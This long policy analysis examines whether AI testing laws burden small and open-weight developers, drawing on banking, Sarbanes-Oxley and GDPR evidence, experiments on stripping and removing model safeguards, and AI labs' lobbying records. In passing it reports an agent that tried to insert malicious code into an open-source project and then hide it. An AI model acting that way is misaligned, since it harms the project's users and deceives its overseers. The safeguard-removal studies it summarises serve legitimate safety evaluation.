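The number of American commercial banks fell from 14,483 in 1984 to 4,027 in 2023, according to farmdoc daily's *An Explanation of the Changes in the Number of Commercial Banks* (2024). *The State and Fate of Community Banking* (Lux and Greene, 2015) reports that community banks' share of the country's banking assets was over 40% in 1994 and was falling long before Dodd-Frank. But after mid-2010, when the law was passed, the share shrank almost twice as fast as it had between 2006 and 2010. This is the main evidence that the law accelerated the decline, but it is weak evidence of cause, because the earlier period includes the financial crisis and the later one had exceptionally low interest rates.

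The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tried to separate these influences. GAO's *Community Banks* reports that the number of community banks fell by about 24% from 2010 to 2017, largely because they merged with each other and few new ones opened. Using a statistical model, GAO attributed most of the decline to the economy, local markets and the characteristics of the banks, and concluded that regulation may have played a small role. In the survey behind the St. Louis follow-up, however, 85% of bankers said that regulatory costs were important when they considered an offer to buy their bank. Both findings can be true if regulatory costs are one of several reasons to sell and seldom the decisive one.

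On average, more than 130 new American banks opened each year from 1976 to 2009, but only four opened in total from 2010 to 2015. In *Where Are All the New Banks?*, Adams and Gramlich (2014) modelled the decision to open a bank in each county, using interest rates and local conditions such as income and population. They estimated that at least 75% of the decline after the crisis would have occurred even if regulation had not changed. New banks' lending margins depend heavily on short-term interest rates, which were close to zero. Existing banks had also almost stopped opening branches in new areas, and rules that apply only to new banks cannot explain that. Adams and Gramlich could not determine how much of the remaining decline was due to regulation, because the new rules coincided with the weak economy.

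Their explanation implies that new banks should have returned when interest rates rose. Rates passed 5% in 2023, yet only nine banks opened that year. *Determinants of De Novo Bank Formation* (Jones, Myers and Wilkinson, 2026), a Kansas City Fed study, instead attributes the decline mainly to technology. Online banking lets large banks serve distant customers cheaply, so a town that once supported a new local bank may no longer need one. Regulation had a smaller effect in the study's model. In 2023 conditions, a sizeable cut (one standard deviation) in the number of pages in the Federal Register, where the US government publishes its rules, would have produced about four more banks a year.

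That estimate is rough too. The Federal Register covers the whole economy, not only banking, and the study has just 64 yearly observations. Spending on information technology rose for most of that time, so its estimated effect may partly reflect anything else that grew steadily, possibly including banking rules. Dodd-Frank probably accelerated an older trend somewhat, but the evidence that small banks pay proportionally more for compliance is much stronger than the evidence that compliance costs made them close.

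### Sarbanes-Oxley and the $75 million line

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 provides clearer evidence of cause and effect. Congress passed it after accounting scandals at listed companies. Section 404 requires managers to assess their company's internal controls, the procedures that prevent errors and fraud in its accounts. An outside auditor must then report on that assessment. The yearly audit of AI developers in Illinois is similar.

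Companies with a public float of at least $75 million had to comply from late 2004. A company's public float is the market value of its shares, excluding those held by directors and controlling shareholders. Regulators repeatedly postponed the requirement for companies below that threshold.

Iliev (2010), in *The effect of SOX section 404*, used the $75 million line to estimate the law's effects. A company with a float of $76 million is normally very similar to one with $74 million, and both face the same economy, interest rates and investors, but only the first has to comply. If audit fees jump at $75 million instead of rising smoothly with size, the law is the likely cause. Bank researchers could not use this design, called a regression discontinuity, for Dodd-Frank as a whole because they had no comparable banks that were exempt from the law. Iliev also compared foreign companies above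 and below $700 million, since those below could delay the auditor's report.

Iliev found that Section 404 made companies report their earnings more conservatively, as Congress had intended, but also imposed real costs. An early version of the study found that audit fees roughly doubled for small companies that had to comply. On balance, compliance reduced small companies' market value. This estimate is most reliable for companies near the size cutoff for compliance and is weak evidence about much larger ones. It also leaves out the law's effects on everyone other than shareholders, because share prices reflect only shareholders' gains and losses.

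The comparison may understate the total cost of the law. Audit fees also rose at companies below the line, according to KU School of Business' *Sarbanes-Oxley increased audit costs even for firms not under the regulation*. Demand for auditors had surged, and qualified ones were scarce in the first year. Comparing companies on either side of the line measures only the extra cost of being covered and misses any price increase that affected everyone. Similarly, once large AI developers must hire auditors every year, an exempt startup that wants an outside evaluation may have to pay more for it.

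### How companies stayed below the line

A threshold also gives companies a reason to stay small. *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2007) compared listed companies that were still exempt from Section 404 with companies of up to $150 million in market value that already had to comply. The second group had little reason to keep its float down, because a company could leave the covered category only if its float and revenue both stayed below $25 million for two years. The paper then made the same comparison for 1999 to 2001, before the law, and subtracted the earlier difference from the later one.

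After the law, exempt companies were 8.5 percentage points more likely than the others to have a float below $75 million the next year, beyond any earlier difference. They invested less in equipment and acquisitions, paid more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares that outsiders held. Some of their methods were short-lived, and regulators measured the float only once a year, on the last business day of a company's second financial quarter. In that quarter, exempt companies published more bad news and reported lower earnings, both of which can lower the share price. Companies closer to the $75 million threshold were more likely to do these things.

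Such behaviour also complicates Iliev's method. If managers can choose which side of the threshold their company falls on, companies just below it are no longer similar to those just above it. A researcher can reduce the problem by sorting companies by the float they had before anyone knew about the rule.

Gao and colleagues did not establish why managers wanted to stay exempt. Some may have wanted to save shareholders money, and others to avoid scrutiny of their own conduct. They also left open whether the exemption was good for society, which would require comparing the investment lost at companies near the threshold with the money saved by all the other small companies.

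### Why mid-sized firms carry the highest share

Data on the whole American economy contradict the pattern suggested by the bank surveys, that the smaller the firm, the heavier the burden. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) estimates the share of firms' wage bills spent on complying with rules, using records of the occupations in each workplace and descriptions of each occupation's tasks. From 2002 to 2014 the average share was between 1.34% and 3.33%, depending on how broadly the paper defined compliance work. In 2014 this spending totalled as much as $239 billion.

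Trebbi and colleagues found that the share was highest in firms with around 500 employees, where it was about 47% higher than in the smallest firms and 18% higher than in the largest. By this measure, the smallest firms bear the lightest burden of the three groups.

The Regulatory Review's *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business* lists three factors that Trebbi and colleagues think may shape this pattern: fixed costs, tiered rules and uneven enforcement. Many American rules exempt small firms, so the burden rises as a firm grows and more rules apply. Once most of them apply, further growth spreads the fixed costs over more employees and the share falls. The bank surveys show mainly the fall, because even a very small bank must obey many rules, such as those against money laundering.

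Wages exclude what firms pay outside lawyers and accountants, although industry surveys put spending on outside advisers at only 2.8% of compliance costs in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing, according to a Cato Institute brief on the study. Very small firms may depend on outsiders more than those averages suggest, and owners who do the paperwork themselves may not appear in occupational records. The records also exclude firms that closed or never opened because of the rules. The true difference between small and mid-sized firms is therefore probably less than 47%. The study describes the pattern across all rules and does not isolate the effect of any one law.

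### What happened after the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018, limits how organisations collect and use personal data. Its main duties apply to organisations of every size. Websites often use outside vendors for advertising, visitor statistics and similar services, and many of these vendors handle visitors' data.

*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) recorded which vendors more than 27,000 popular websites used before and after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in May 2018. Within a week, websites' use of vendors fell by 15% for visitors from the EU. The websites were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, and concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%. The increase came mainly from vendors that use personal data, and from the larger relative shares of vendors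 owned by Google and Facebook.

The law very likely caused the immediate changes, because few other events could have had such a sudden effect that week. Its longer-term effect is less certain. By the end of 2018 both changes had disappeared overall, though they persisted among advertising vendors, the group regulators were watching most closely. The study measured how many websites used each vendor, not vendors' prices or profits, so it does not show that Google earned more as a result.

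Here the law worked by making customers cautious. A website shares responsibility for the data it passes to vendors, so it may consider a well-known vendor safer. A testing law could similarly lead businesses that buy AI services to prefer OpenAI to a startup, even if the law doesn't cover the startup.

Mobile apps fared worse. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They attributed the exit of about a third of the available apps to the GDPR, and found that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. Using a model of how developers decide to enter the market and how users choose apps, they estimated that the law would eventually reduce both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third, not counting the value of better privacy.

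The timing again suggests that the law was the cause, but the evidence is weaker than for website vendors. The GDPR reached the whole European app market at once, so there was no unaffected group to compare with, as there was with companies just below $75 million. Google also changed its store rules in the same months, which could have removed some apps. Some of the apps that left may have depended on the kind of data collection that the law was meant to stop. The fall in new apps is probably a greater loss than the exits, because nobody can tell in advance which new apps would have become popular.

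### Crossing the revenue line in AI

A size threshold would have exempted many of the small developers that apparently gave up after the GDPR. The expensive duties in the state AI laws begin at $500 million in revenue, so the heaviest relative burden should fall on companies just above that threshold, which are more likely to be successful challengers such as Mistral than university groups or new startups.

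The revenue threshold could also discourage growth, though probably not by much. Suppose the framework and yearly audit cost $5 million and a developer keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar of sales. A company at $500 million would need $25 million in additional sales to cover that cost. If its revenue doubles every year, it will pass through that range in less than a month, and few managers would hold back such a company to avoid an audit. A company might hesitate if it is growing more slowly or expects later laws to attach more duties to the same threshold. The managers in Gao and colleagues' study had a similar reason to value their exemption, because being classed as small could also spare them from future rules.

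Bunching is more likely at the EU's computing threshold, because developers decide in advance how long to train a model. Researchers could in principle estimate the cost of the EU's rules from the number of models just below the threshold, as Alvero and colleagues did with banks, but there may be too few frontier models for a reliable estimate.

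## Experiments on whether open release is riskier

The case for heavier testing requirements on open-weight developers than on closed ones depends on how much danger an open release adds. Since 2025, researchers and governments have measured parts of that danger, mainly in hacking and biology.

### Marginal risk now and later

Marginal risk is the harm people would do with a released model minus the harm they would do without it. The harm without it includes what they would do with other available tools, such as search engines, older open models, and closed services whose safeguards they can bypass. A model that gives detailed help with an attack adds almost no risk if several downloadable models already give the same help.

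The harm that an open release adds changes with time. When a developer publishes weights more capable than any others available, the release adds whatever harm the new capability makes possible. Once other developers have published equally capable models, the first model adds little, because an attacker who couldn't get it would use another.

Measuring only marginal risk can also hide a cumulative increase. If each of ten successive releases is one point more dangerous than the best model before it, every developer can truthfully report a marginal risk of one point, even though the total danger has risen by ten. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, warn that open releases could reach dangerous levels this way without a clear jump, and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well.

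### OpenAI's attack on its own model

The study by Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI helped the company decide whether to release gpt-oss, its first open language model in about five years. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company wanted to know whether an attacker could raise the larger model to "High" capability in biology or hacking, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. In biology, "High" means that a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats.

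The researchers imagined an attacker who had expert staff and millions of dollars for computing but could not build such a model from scratch. They trained one version of gpt-oss to comply with nearly every request, with little loss of general ability. They then trained it further in biology, with access to a web browser, and separately in hacking. They compared the results with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below High.

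In biology, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four internal tests and did worse on the other three. On outside tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and three to five points above DeepSeek's R1. On most of the biology tests, some existing open model already scored at or near the level of the unaltered gpt-oss. The hacking training hardly helped, and neither gpt-oss nor o3 succeeded without hints in any of five simulated network attacks. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the altered model did not reach the High level, and the company released gpt-oss.

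The comparison probably overstates what gpt-oss added, because OpenAI did not give the rival open models the same harmful training. But it may understate what a skilled attacker could achieve, because the training data was limited and the tools were simple. OpenAI was also judging its own release, although it consulted outside reviewers. The study is better evidence that a developer can test for the worst case than that open models are safe in general, and it concerns a model from 2025.

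Most of the biology tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, and high scores may not translate into practical help. *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* (Provos, 2026) cites an eight-week randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks. Of those who could use frontier models, 5.2% completed the core workflow, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The model users got further on some intermediate steps. The trial used models from mid-2025 and does not rule out a larger effect today, but it is a reason not to treat a high score on a biology test as proof that a model is dangerous.

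### Government tests of DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier. In July, CAISI examined a stronger open model, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten tasks to build a working attack on a known software flaw. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than the American models in the comparison.

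Kimi K3 followed within weeks. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American institutes had it attack a simulated corporate network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. They also tested it on 41 flaws in the software Chrome uses to run web pages' code. The figure for GLM-5.2 in the second row comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

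| | GLM-5.2 (open) | Kimi K3 (open) | Most capable US models (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in the network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Browser flaws, out of 41, that the model exploited to run any code it chose | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |

K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models did so in six or seven. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real attack would be harder. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, also reports a clear improvement over GLM-5.2, but K3 had no verified success on Irregular's hardest set of problems.

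K3 therefore added to the capabilities attackers could download, even though it was well behind the best closed models. The table may understate how much it added for attackers who can't get round a closed model's safeguards. The institutes tested the American models with the developers' outer safeguards switched off, but the public gets them with the safeguards on. Someone who downloads K3 faces no outer safeguards, and K3's own training did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

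The government tests also leave out the worst case. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 as Z.ai had published it and describes the safeguard results as a lower bound, because users can remove an open model's refusals. The institutes did not try to make GLM-5.2 or K3 more capable through further training, which OpenAI tried with gpt-oss.

### Building safety into the weights

If a developer could permanently remove dangerous knowledge from a model, most of the difference in risk between open and closed release would disappear. The most promising method so far is to keep that knowledge out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models, some on text filtered to remove documents about potentially dangerous biology. The strictest filter removed 8 to 9% of documents. A more selective filter added less than 1% to the computing needed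 for training.

The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics and did about as well as the others on unrelated ones. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material by training them on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added afterwards. But they could still use dangerous information included in the prompt, and no defence in the study withstood further training combined with such prompts.

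Filtering has to be thorough to work. OpenAI filtered some hazardous text out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets, yet the model did about as well in biology as a comparable closed model trained without the halving. *Deep Ignorance* also tested small models, using quizzes about related knowledge rather than attempts to do harm. Filtering may work less well for hacking, since the skills overlap with ordinary programming.

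Removing a capability after training would be more convenient, because a developer could wait until a test revealed a problem. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, tried existing methods on public models, using harmless stand-ins such as geography facts and a programming language. No method could remove the capability, withstand attempts to restore it and leave related skills intact all at once. Both researchers work at Reflection AI, which would benefit from a working method, so their negative result is more credible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly reports that the best methods of this kind resist only a modest amount of hostile retraining.

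A newer approach confines dangerous knowledge to removable parts of the model. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) at AE Studio and Anthropic added a small module for each sensitive subject, such as virology or cybersecurity. During training, text on a subject always updates that subject's module and only sometimes updates the rest of the model. The developer can then delete modules, so one training run produces several versions of the model. A company could offer the full model to vetted laboratories and publish the weights without the virology module.

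In models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering the data. Some ability on the deleted topic remains, because general ability carries over. In an experiment with children's stories, a model without the module for one topic still handled that topic as well as a normal model that had done 61% of its training. Roland and colleagues tested the method only against an attacker who retrained the model on about half a million tokens, while O'Brien and colleagues used about 600 times as many. Until someone tests deletion against that much retraining, and on much larger models, a developer can't rely on it to remove dangerous capabilities before a release.

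These results also mean that failing a safety test burdens an open-weight developer more than a closed one, even if the test itself costs both the same. An open-weight developer can't fall back on hosted filters, so it may have to train a new model on filtered data, which a startup may not be able to afford, or withhold the weights.

### Closed models' incidents and open models' uses

Keeping weights private evidently does not prevent serious incidents, since many of the most serious known incidents of 2026 involved closed models. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and MacCarthy cites a UK AISI report that an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and then tried to hide what it had done.

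The incidents are weaker evidence that closed models are more dangerous. The closed models were the most capable of their time, and companies gave them difficult security tasks with little supervision. Their developers also kept logs that investigators could read, whereas an open model on a private server could do the same thing without anyone reporting it. A fair comparison would need the number of incidents per hour of similar use, which nobody has published.

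There may be no reason to treat open weights differently for risks of this kind, where a model acts against its users' wishes. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) leave loss of control out of their list of risks specific to open models because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. Z.ai, which has a commercial interest in openness, wrote the framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing group that works on AI safety.

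Open weights have also helped defenders, as when Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse the July break-in. According to Provos, the model processed more than 17,000 recorded events within hours, and no stolen passwords or attack data left the company. A closed developer could offer vetted defenders a less restricted model that wouldn't refuse such work, but a victim would have to arrange access before the attack and would still have to send sensitive data to another company.

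GLM-5.2 rarely refuses technical hacking work, which made it useful to Hugging Face and also makes it useful to attackers. Whether defenders or attackers gain more probably depends on the field. A software company can install a fix within days of finding a flaw, though many take weeks. Biological defences can take years, as Amodei pointed out in July.

Much of the research described here required open weights. Proud and Fram worked on models that Alibaba and Google had published, and O'Brien and colleagues released their own so that others could check the results. This is a strong argument for publishing small and medium-sized models, which most of these experiments used. The argument is weaker for the most capable model available, though some faults may appear only in larger models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that malicious users can also study open models to find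 weaknesses in similar closed ones.

### What it costs that nobody can recall the weights

Suppose a model has a flaw that causes one unit of harm a month. If the model is closed and the developer fixes the flaw after two months, the total harm is 2 units. If the model is open and people keep using the flawed version for 24 months, the total is 24 units, twelve times as much.

The second figure is too high if other models would have caused some of the harm anyway. Suppose that comparable models become available after a months and would then cause a share s of the same harm. An open release used for T months then adds

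a + s̄(T − a), where s̄ = 1 − s.

If equally harmful models arrive after six months and would completely replace this one, only the first six months count and the open release adds 6. Six months is a plausible delay if the released model is at the closed frontier, because UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two leading open models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier.

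The last two columns of the table show what a test would save if it had a 50% chance of finding the flaw before release and the developer fixed it if found.

| Harm that other models would have caused anyway | Added by closed release | Added by open release | Saved by testing, closed | Saved by testing, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 24 | 1 | 12 |
| Half, from the seventh month | 2 | 15 | 1 | 7.5 |
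| All, from the seventh month | 2 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| All, from the start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The same reasoning applies to a rare disaster. If a dangerous capability carries a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each month, the chance is 0.2% over two months and about 2.4% over 24.

The calculation is least favourable to open models when the harm is deliberate, because someone who wants to build a weapon will keep the old copy after a corrected version is released. If the harm is accidental, as when a model tends to delete files, most users will want the corrected version. If four-fifths of use moves to it after two months, the total is 6.4 instead of 24, even with no other models to consider.

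The closed figure may also be too low. *Beyond the Binary* points out that even heavily protected closed models remain vulnerable to jailbreaks. If a closed developer took six months to stop a jailbreak, and equally harmful open models also arrived after six months, both releases would add 6. The case for treating open models differently therefore depends on closed developers fixing their models quickly.

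### How much extra testing this justifies

In the example, a test before an open release prevents three to twelve times as much harm as the same test of a closed model, provided the model has a dangerous capability that people cannot already get elsewhere. The difference is a good reason for a more thorough test, including attempts to alter the model, which could raise the high estimate of testing costs from $10 million to $16 million. It does not justify a ban on open release, because the test may find that the altered model is still harmless.

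The argument for extra testing does not apply to models without dangerous capabilities, because a flaw that causes no serious harm in a month will cause none in 24 months, however many copies exist. Amodei accepts this, and in Anthropic's July statement he called such open models "a public good". He wants testing to determine whether capable open models are riskier. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a commentary against restricting open models, accepts that governments could require outside evaluation before release if necessary.

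Regulators still need a way to tell which models fall below that level without making small developers pay for expensive testing to show that they don't need it. A short set of standard capability tests could do this for tens of thousands of dollars, and only models that scored high would need the full programme.

Tse and colleagues would instead set the amount of testing by a model's distance from the closed frontier. Models beyond the frontier would face the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, models level with it would face standard tests, and models well below it would face simplified ones. The scheme is easy to apply and spares most small developers. But K3 was well below the frontier in hacking and could still attack a poorly defended network. As the frontier advances, models "well below it" will also become more dangerous. A safer rule would combine a fixed threshold of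 dangerous capability with a comparison to the best open models already available, after testers have altered those models in the same way as the new one.

The extra testing should also focus on deliberate misuse in hacking and biology. If Tse and colleagues are right about loss of control, open and closed models need the same tests for that risk.

### Whether testing is pointless if users can strip the safeguards

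Opponents of testing open models argue that criminals will use a different version from the one tested. MacCarthy rejects this argument but gives an example of the problem. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked an open Chinese model with its guardrails removed how to make a dangerous virus to start a pandemic, and the model answered. MacCarthy does not report whether the answer was correct. Provos had an earlier GLM model plan a harmless yeast experiment and found that it mixed established methods with invented components. An answer is therefore evidence that the model no longer refuses, but not that it can do what the user wants.

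The objection is correct about tests that only count how often a model refuses harmful requests. They show little about what a malicious user could do with an open model, because that user can alter it. They still help predict what happens among ordinary users, most of whom have no reason to alter the model. But a law that required only refusal tests would burden open-weight developers and do little about the danger used to justify it.

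If testers remove a model's refusals before measuring what it can do, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, an attacker who removes them after release does not make the result obsolete. Tse and colleagues consider such worst-case tests a necessary step before releasing weights. But attackers may later find better training methods or connect the model to new tools, so a pass shows only that good testers could not make the model dangerous at the time.

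A capability test is useful only if the developer can act on the result. Before publication, the developer can delay the release, withhold the weights or publish a weaker model. Provos, like other opponents, objects that a rule requiring such tests would bind only law-abiding American companies. He is right that the test prevents little when equally capable weights are already available from abroad (the last row of the table). If they are not, the first developer to publish determines when everyone else gets the capability, and testing that model can prevent a great deal.

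Chinese developers have sometimes left time for such tests. In August, Z.ai let vetted security partners examine GLM-5.3 first, then widened access, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Moonshot gave itself up to eleven days after introducing K3 to publish the weights, and the British and American institutes released their assessment four days before that deadline. That was early enough to inform a decision about the weights, but the institutes had run only a few hacking tests and no biology tests.

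## The lobbying record

Since 2022, most of the leading closed labs have pushed for lighter rules for themselves. Anthropic has asked for stricter rules more often than the others, but its public proposals exempt nearly all small developers. If these labs wanted testing rules in order to burden competitors, they would probably have pushed for rules that cover smaller and open-weight developers.

### Positions on six measures

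| Measure | Supported it or wanted it stricter | Opposed it or wanted it weaker |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (drafting, 2022–23) and its Code of Practice (July 2025) | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code | OpenAI and Google sought lighter duties in the draft Act; Meta refused to sign the code |
| California SB 1047 (August 2024) | Anthropic, cautiously, after amendments | OpenAI, Google, Meta, the investors Andreessen Horowitz |
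| California SB 53 (September 2025) | Anthropic | Andreessen Horowitz |
| New York RAISE Act (June to December 2025) | OpenAI and Anthropic, in its final form | Andreessen Horowitz; an Anthropic founder criticised the first version |
| Massachusetts bills (summer 2026) | Anthropic, the stricter bill | OpenAI, which endorsed a weaker one; Google |
| Federal rules (June to November 2026) | Anthropic; OpenAI, with an emphasis on replacing state laws | Nvidia organised the July letter against "premature restrictions" on open models |

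In 2022 OpenAI argued to EU officials that the AI Act should not automatically classify general-purpose models such as GPT-3 as high-risk, according to documents that Time magazine obtained and reported on in June 2023. Google had lobbied for a similar outcome, and the final Act did not classify such models as high-risk. Mistral, which publishes open-weight models, also lobbied against binding duties in late 2023, so open and closed developers wanted much the same thing from this law.

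OpenAI opposed SB 1047, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier AI. Anthropic asked for amendments, including limits on the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reports that after legislators made some of these changes, Amodei wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. In August 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had also objected that the bill covered companies that were too small.

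Anthropic was the first large AI company to endorse SB 53, according to KQED's *SF’s Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. The office of Senator Scott Wiener, who sponsored the bill, said it would write into law safety commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made voluntarily, to create "a level playing field". Such a law costs companies less if they already comply, so it could be a way to burden rivals. But SB 53's larger duties start at $500 million in revenue, and the rivals it could burden were mostly other large companies.

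Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, criticised the first version of New York's RAISE Act in June 2025, partly because he thought its fines were a risk to smaller companies. One of the bill's sponsors replied that the bill did not apply to small companies. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the version the governor signed in December, which was closer to California's law.

In Massachusetts, Anthropic and OpenAI backed rival bills. The bill Anthropic backed required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports, and allowed the state attorney general to sue for civil penalties. The bill OpenAI endorsed weeks later had none of these provisions, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes a state Senate proposal with evaluations every four months,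 probably another version of the stricter bill. If the closed labs had a common plan to impose expensive tests, they would probably have supported the same bill.

OpenAI and Anthropic published competing plans for federal rules eight days apart in June 2026. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's plan gave far more detail on preemption, meaning that federal law would override state law, than on the thresholds, the measurement methods or the bodies that would assess models. If Congress enacted preemption first, the state laws would lapse before the federal tests existed.

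### Money for elections and lobbying

In August 2025 opponents of state AI rules launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections), with more than $100 million. Its main backers were Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who gave his own money. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Meta set up separate committees to support state candidates who favour the industry. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

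An OpenAI executive and a leading startup investor paid for the same campaign against state regulation, while Anthropic paid for a smaller opposing campaign. The donations show which candidates the donors wanted to win, but not which clauses of a bill they cared about.

In federal disclosures for 2024, Meta reported spending $24.4 million on lobbying, OpenAI $1.76 million and Anthropic $720,000. These totals cover every subject, so they don't show how much each company spent lobbying on AI safety testing. Meta's lobbyists also work on matters such as privacy and child safety.

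### Anthropic's framework of June 2026

On 10 June, Amodei called for mandatory federal testing, going beyond President Trump's executive order of the week before (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). Anthropic's accompanying proposal, the Advanced AI Framework (2026), covers developers that build models taking more than 10²⁵ operations to train, if they also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

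The computing threshold is a tenth of the one in the state laws, but the financial conditions exclude university groups, non-profits such as Ai2 and most startups. The spending condition matters most for an open-weight startup, because it could cover a company with rich investors before the company had sold anything. That cannot happen under the larger duties in the state laws. Such a startup would still be better off than under the FRONTIER Act, whose audit duty can apply to developers that spend $1 billion over three years.

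Covered developers would have to test for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. They would have to publish a safety framework, a report with each materially more capable model, and an overall risk assessment every six months. Each would also need an independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, have access to the developer's most capable models, and publish its own review.

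In its framework, Anthropic leaves open how the government should stop dangerous models and lists several options. An agency could act if a developer failed to publish the required reports, if its evaluator was unqualified or lacked time and access, or if the risk assessment or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could fine the developer, forbid it to deploy further models until it had corrected the problem, or in extreme cases require it to restrict models already in use. To prevent abuse, Anthropic suggests requiring the agency to seek these remedies in court.

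These duties would cost Anthropic very little for its size. Its annual revenue was running at $65 billion by August, according to Kahn. Even if it spent $20 million a year on testing, enough for two of the most expensive programmes estimated earlier, that would be 0.03% of its revenue, compared with 4% for a developer just above the $500 million threshold. Anthropic's willingness to pay is therefore weak evidence of good faith, but the framework would exempt most of the companies that a fixed cost could drive out.

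### What the framework would mean for open weights

The proposed obligations do not exempt open-weight models or mention them separately. One option is a duty to restrict access to a model already in use, which a developer cannot do for copies that others hold. An open-weight developer could stop distributing the model and switch off its own service, and a court might accept that as enough, but the framework does not provide for this.

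Other terms would be harder, though not impossible, for open-weight developers to satisfy. The evaluator would judge a model "as deployed", taking its safeguards into account, which favours closed models with hosted filters. The definition of a reportable incident also includes "unauthorized, deliberate, malicious modification" of a model's weights. This was probably meant for saboteurs inside a lab, but read literally, it might cover a stranger who strips the safeguards from a downloaded copy in breach of the licence. The developer would then have to report each case it discovered, which might be dozens a week for a popular model.

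The provisions on distillation have the clearest commercial value for closed labs. Covered developers would monitor for unauthorised attempts to train on their models' outputs and share what they found with the government and each other. The framework proposes no penalty for distillation, but the reports could support sanctions against Chinese open-weight developers. The provisions also have a safety argument, since distillation can copy a model's abilities without its safeguards.

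One of the framework's optional safeguards, however, would require the agency to hold all covered models of equivalent capabilities to the same standards. It would also forbid the agency from disadvantaging a developer for reasons unrelated to its model's evaluation record or dangerous capabilities. If legislators included that clause, an open-weight developer could use it in court against an official who treated openness itself as a violation. The clause would not help a developer whose model failed because its safeguards could be removed.

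### Sacks and Amodei

The August quarrel between Sacks and Amodei began when the investor Gavin Baker said on "All In", a podcast Sacks co-hosts, that several people had told him Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. An Anthropic executive called this "complete and utter nonsense", according to Kahn. Sacks repeated his charge of regulatory capture and wrote that Amodei thought frontier AI was too powerful to distribute, while he himself thought it was too powerful to centralise.

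Amodei rejected the idea that the only choice is between regulation that concentrates power and freedom that spreads it. He argued that fair institutions, such as courts, can also limit the powerful. He thinks open weights help only somewhat, because they move power towards whoever owns the most chips.

Amodei's claim that Anthropic tries to favour smaller competitors fits Anthropic's main proposals. SB 53 and the June framework spare most small developers, and Anthropic objected to the lower threshold in SB 1047. Sacks charges, in Kahn's paraphrase, that Anthropic wants rules that only it can easily comply with, but OpenAI, Google and Meta could comply with the June framework about as easily. The charge is more plausible when applied to open-weight competitors at the frontier, which would face the same tests as Anthropic but have fewer ways to pass them.

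### The draft bill that leaked

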